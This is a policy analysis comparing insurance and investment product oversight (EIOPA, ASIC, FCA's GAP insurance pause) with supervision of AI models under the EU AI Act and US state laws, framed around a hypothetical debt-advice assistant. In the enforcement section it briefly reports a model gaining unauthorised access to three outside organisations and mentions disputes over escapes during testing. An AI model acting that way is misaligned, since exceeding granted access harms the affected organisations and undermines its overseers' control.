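The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national insurance supervisors, much as ESMA coordinates the supervisors of investment firms. Its *Peer Review on Product Oversight and Governance (POG)* (2023) covers how 30 national authorities supervised compliance with the product governance rules from October 2018, when they took effect, to March 2022. It focuses on insurance policies that also invest the customer's money. Each authority described its own work in a questionnaire, and the reviewers followed up in writing, by video call or, in four cases, with a visit.

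EIOPA recommended 110 actions in five areas: organisation and staffing, setting priorities by risk, telling firms what the authority expects, internal methods, and inspections. Six authorities broadly met expectations and received one recommendation each. Eighteen met few expectations, and 16 of those, including Germany's and Spain's, needed to improve in all five areas. The other six fell in between.

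Many authorities had assigned very few people to the work. Most had also not turned the broad principles in the rules into specific expectations. For example, the rules require a sufficiently detailed target market. An authority that has not decided how much detail is sufficient can check that a document exists but not whether it is good enough. It will also struggle to penalise an insurer whose target market is "anyone who owns a car". Some authorities told EIOPA that the broad principles had made it hard to supervise firms and, in some cases, to impose sanctions.

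Supervisors shared some of the faults of the firms they supervised. Most said they used EIOPA's handbook on product governance, but very few could provide concrete evidence that they did. Many relied on questionnaires or a small part of a general inspection to check that insurers had the right arrangements.

The number of recommendations is a rough measure, because a missing manual counts as much as a lack of inspections. The review also left out improvements made after March 2022. It covered only the supervision of manufacturers, so supervision of brokers and other distributors could have been better or worse.

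EIOPA (2026) reported in June that more authorities were choosing which products to examine by the risk to customers, and that authorities had explained more clearly what they expected. In several cases their work had led to product changes, lower costs or product withdrawals. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Says Insurance Supervisors Are Looking Beyond Compliance as Product Oversight Matures*, authorities had completed 62 percent of the recommended actions and partly completed 26 percent, and had yet to complete the other 12 percent. Reorganising teams, developing methods and hiring specialists took longest.

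Nearly eight years after the rules took effect, more than a third of the recommended actions were unfinished. AI supervisors face a similar task with less experience. For instance, EU law requires a developer's documents to give integrators a good understanding of its model's capabilities and limitations, and supervisors have to decide whether a 200-word description does that.

### Stopping sales in Australia

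ASIC can halt sales of a product without first winning a court case. An interim stop order normally lasts up to 21 days, during which the issuer can respond or fix the problem. ASIC can then lift the order or, after a hearing, make a final one.

ASIC's first 26 interim orders on investment products covered 18 issuers and about A$6.6 billion in investments. ASIC (2023) reported that 12 of the issuers had amended 18 target market determinations and five had withdrawn seven products. These amendments and withdrawals account for 25 of the 26 products.

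ASIC did this in about nine months. The Firstmac case took more than two years from the start of the investigation to the court's ruling. A stop order is quick partly because the issuer loses sales every day the order is in force and can usually end it by correcting a document. The facts are also relatively easy to establish, since ASIC can compare the document with what the fund holds.

However, an amended document protects customers only if distributors follow it, and ASIC found in 2024 that many issuers did little to check whether they did. An order also doesn't help people who have already invested, although they keep their investment. Withdrawing an AI model would be more disruptive, so a regulator could instead stop the developer from accepting new customers for a particular use, such as consumer finance, until the developer had fixed the fault.

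### The UK's pause on GAP insurance

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the gap between what a car cost and what motor insurance pays if the car is stolen or destroyed in an accident. If the car cost £15,000 and is now worth £14,000, motor insurance pays £14,000 and GAP insurance pays the other £1,000. Some policies cover the outstanding loan instead. Most people buy GAP insurance from the dealer who sells them the car.

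The FCA first tried to improve the market by regulating the sellers, after finding that insurers paid out only about 10 percent of premiums in claims between 2008 and 2012. From September 2015, dealers had to give customers information about the product and wait two clear days before completing the sale. *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) estimated that dealers' sales were 16 to 23 percent lower than they would have been without the rules. Customers became more than twice as likely to shop around. But the effect on dealers' prices was much smaller than the fall of up to 17 percent that the FCA had expected.

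In September 2023 the FCA asked the insurers to prove that their policies offered fair value. The average premium was £330. In 2022, 1.5 percent of policyholders made a claim and the average payout was £608, so insurers paid out about £9 per policy that year. In some cases, more than 70 percent of the premium went on commission.

A former employee of a GAP broker later objected that most policies last three or four years, while the FCA had counted only the first year's claims. Four years of claims at the 2022 rate would still total only about £36, or 11 percent of the average premium. Claims might become more frequent or expensive as a car ages, but they would have to rise a lot to change the conclusion.

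The FCA considered the insurers' answers inadequate. In February 2024, firms with 80 percent of the market agreed to pause sales at the FCA's request (FCA, 2024). According to the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about UK financial regulators, six large insurers stopped selling first so that seven smaller ones could keep the product available. The smaller insurers could not take on new distributors, because that would have let them win business from firms that had paused.

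The FCA twice postponed the deadline for the smaller insurers to stop selling GAP insurance, because none of the large ones had yet shown that its policies were good value. By May it could extend the deadline again, let all the firms sell for another four weeks, or accept a short period with no GAP insurance on sale. It chose the short period, which it estimated would last three to four weeks. Customers can often buy GAP insurance only within about 90 days of buying the car, so some may have missed their chance. The Commissioner nevertheless found the decision reasonable.

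By 24 May 2024, the FCA had given four insurers permission to resume sales, and it said that those that had restarted were paying materially lower commission. The FCA lifted the restrictions separately for each sales channel. A second report by the Complaints Commissioner (2026) describes one large insurer that could resume sales through online distributors in June 2024 and through brokers in July, but not through car dealers until January 2025.

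The available figures on value are hard to interpret. For GAP policies sold separately from the car, FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* gives claims as 7 percent of premiums in 2022, 22 percent in 2023, 104 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. The high 2024 figure does not mean that customers got a better deal, because the ratio also rises when sales fall. If insurers sell £100 million of policies and pay £7 million in claims, the ratio is 7 percent. If sales then drop to £7 million while claims on older policies stay the same, the ratio rises to 100 percent. The FCA warns that even the 2025 figure may not yet represent the product's value.

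Some dealers may still be overcharging. The broker's former employee complained that dealers had quoted about £1,200 for a policy that his firm sold for £300 to £400, with identical cover from the same insurer. He had lost commission and then his job after the pause, so he had reason to criticise it. The Commissioner did not investigate this complaint because the FCA had not yet done so, but the FCA agreed to look into it.

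The FCA said it was more practical to act on insurers because it could deal with about 20 of them instead of nearly 4,500 dealerships. Its rules also already made insurers responsible for value throughout the chain. The same reasoning supports acting on AI developers when a fault appears in thousands of products. But an authority that acts only on the maker may not learn whether the seller has changed its behaviour, and the complaint about dealers' prices is a reason to check both.

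The pause also gave other insurers a reason to improve. In August 2024, the FCA warned that it could do the same in other markets (Insurance Times, 2024). The warning was hard to dismiss because insurers had just seen 80 percent of a market stop selling.

### Who can inspect and fine whom under the EU AI Act

In the EU, different authorities supervise the maker and the seller of an AI product. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems and the organisations that use them, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The table shows how this applies to the debt-advice assistant if the lender is in the EU.

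| Firm | Authority | What the authority can do as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Office | Demand documents, test the model, require safety measures, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer |
| Software firm | National AI authority | Enforce the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as telling borrowers that they are dealing with an AI |
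| Lender | National AI authority | Enforce the bans and any transparency rules that apply to deployers |
| Lender | National financial supervisor | Enforce financial law, including rules on the treatment of borrowers |

From December 2027, the high-risk rules will give national authorities more powers, but only if the assistant does something like judging creditworthiness. For high-risk systems that banks and other regulated firms use in their financial services, the Act normally makes the financial supervisor the AI authority too.

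The AI Office gained its powers over developers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. First, the office can request information. Second, if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. Third, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

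Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also be fined for refusing a request for information, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and can use formal powers if those are not enough.

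Staffing may limit how often the office can use those powers. Christoph describes the team overseeing the most advanced models as small, and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In 2022, many insurance supervisors similarly had legal powers but too few experienced staff to use them well.

### Enforcement so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

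Some requests followed serious incidents. The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

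As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is still disputed whether the Act covers escapes during testing.

Four months is too short a time to judge the AI Office by its results, but its first public cases concern cyberattacks, and such incidents could easily occupy most of its limited staff. That would be a reasonable priority, but it would leave little time for checking whether developers send integrators useful documents, which matters more for the borrower.

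The AI Office now has a reporting channel for downstream providers, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help a software firm whose model developer ignores its questions about a fault. But the firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier that can cut off its access, so the office needs to protect the identity of firms that report.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office's powers over developers. Several states have passed their own laws, which apply to different firms.

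| Law | Who it binds | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish safety frameworks, report safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
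| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; developers inform deployers, and deployers assess the system's impact and notify consumers | February 2026, later postponed to June 2026 |

Colorado's lawmakers kept debating narrower versions of the Act after postponing it, so a firm should check the current text and start date before relying on these details. The 2024 text is still a useful example of a different design.

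California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers at the top of the chain. If the lender operated in those states, their laws would not require anyone to check the software firm's tests or the lender's choice of customers. This fits the laws' purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes that a developer can cause or prevent regardless of what its customers build. Illinois's audits could show whether a developer follows its published framework, which a regulator with few technical staff would struggle to establish alone.

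Colorado's 2024 text comes much closer to product governance. It would treat the software firm as the assistant's developer and the lender as its deployer, and would require the software firm to give the lender the information needed to assess the system's impact. The state attorney general would enforce both firms' duties, so one office could trace a fault from the lender back to the software firm, as the FCA can with a broker and an insurer.

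But the text covers only systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a home, and it mainly addresses discrimination. It would cover the assistant if the lender used it to decide who gets credit, but probably not while the assistant only tells borrowers which debt to pay first. Bad advice about the rent would therefore fall outside all four laws, unless it also broke a more general consumer protection law.

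### Harms that fall between two authorities

One authority may know about a harm but have no power over its cause, while another has that power but never hears about the harm. The table shows how this problem applies to the assistant, again assuming the lender is in the EU.

| Harm | Who may hear of it first | Who has power over the cause | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In long conversations, the model stops putting rent first | The lender's financial supervisor | The AI Office, if the fault breaches the developer's duties | Nobody has to tell the AI Office, and bad debt advice is unlikely to count as a systemic risk |
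| A model update leads the assistant to give 1,000 customers the wrong balance | The lender's financial supervisor | The AI Office for the model; no authority has clear power over the software firm's testing | Each authority can treat the problem as another's responsibility |
| The software firm's fine-tuning makes the assistant approve plans to skip the rent | The lender's financial supervisor | No AI authority has clear power | The training is too small to make the firm a model provider, and the assistant is not high-risk |
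| The assistant's estimates lead the lender to refuse credit to certain neighbourhoods | The lender's financial supervisor | The same supervisor, as AI authority from December 2027 | It may need information that only the developer has |

In the last case, where the assistant is high-risk, the Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The authority has no such right in the other three cases because the assistant isn't high-risk.

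The AI Office might be able to intervene in the rent case by checking whether the developer's documents gave the software firm a good understanding of the model's limitations. However, Annex XII does not list known faults among the information developers must supply, so the developer could argue that it had met the requirements.

The financial supervisor can act more quickly. It can tell the lender to fix the assistant or remove it from the app, even if the supervisor never finds out why the advice was wrong. That protects this lender's customers but not those of the other lenders that use the same assistant. The UK has the same difficulty, because the FCA supervises the lender but ordinarily has no power over the software firm or the developer.

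A pattern of complaints is even harder to spot when the lenders are in different countries. Suppose two lenders in each of four EU countries use the assistant, and each lender receives ten complaints about wrong balances. A national supervisor that collected every complaint in its country would see only 20, and might reasonably decide that other problems were more urgent. The AI Office could recognise a pattern if it saw all 80, but none of the four supervisors has to send it anything.

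The supervisors could solve much of this by sending the AI Office a short notice whenever a fault seemed to come from a model. The notice would need only the model's version, the number of complaints and an invented conversation that reproduced the error. The AI Office could combine notices about the same model, ask the developer to test it with the invented conversations, and tell all four supervisors the result within 30 days, the limit that already applies to information about high-risk systems.
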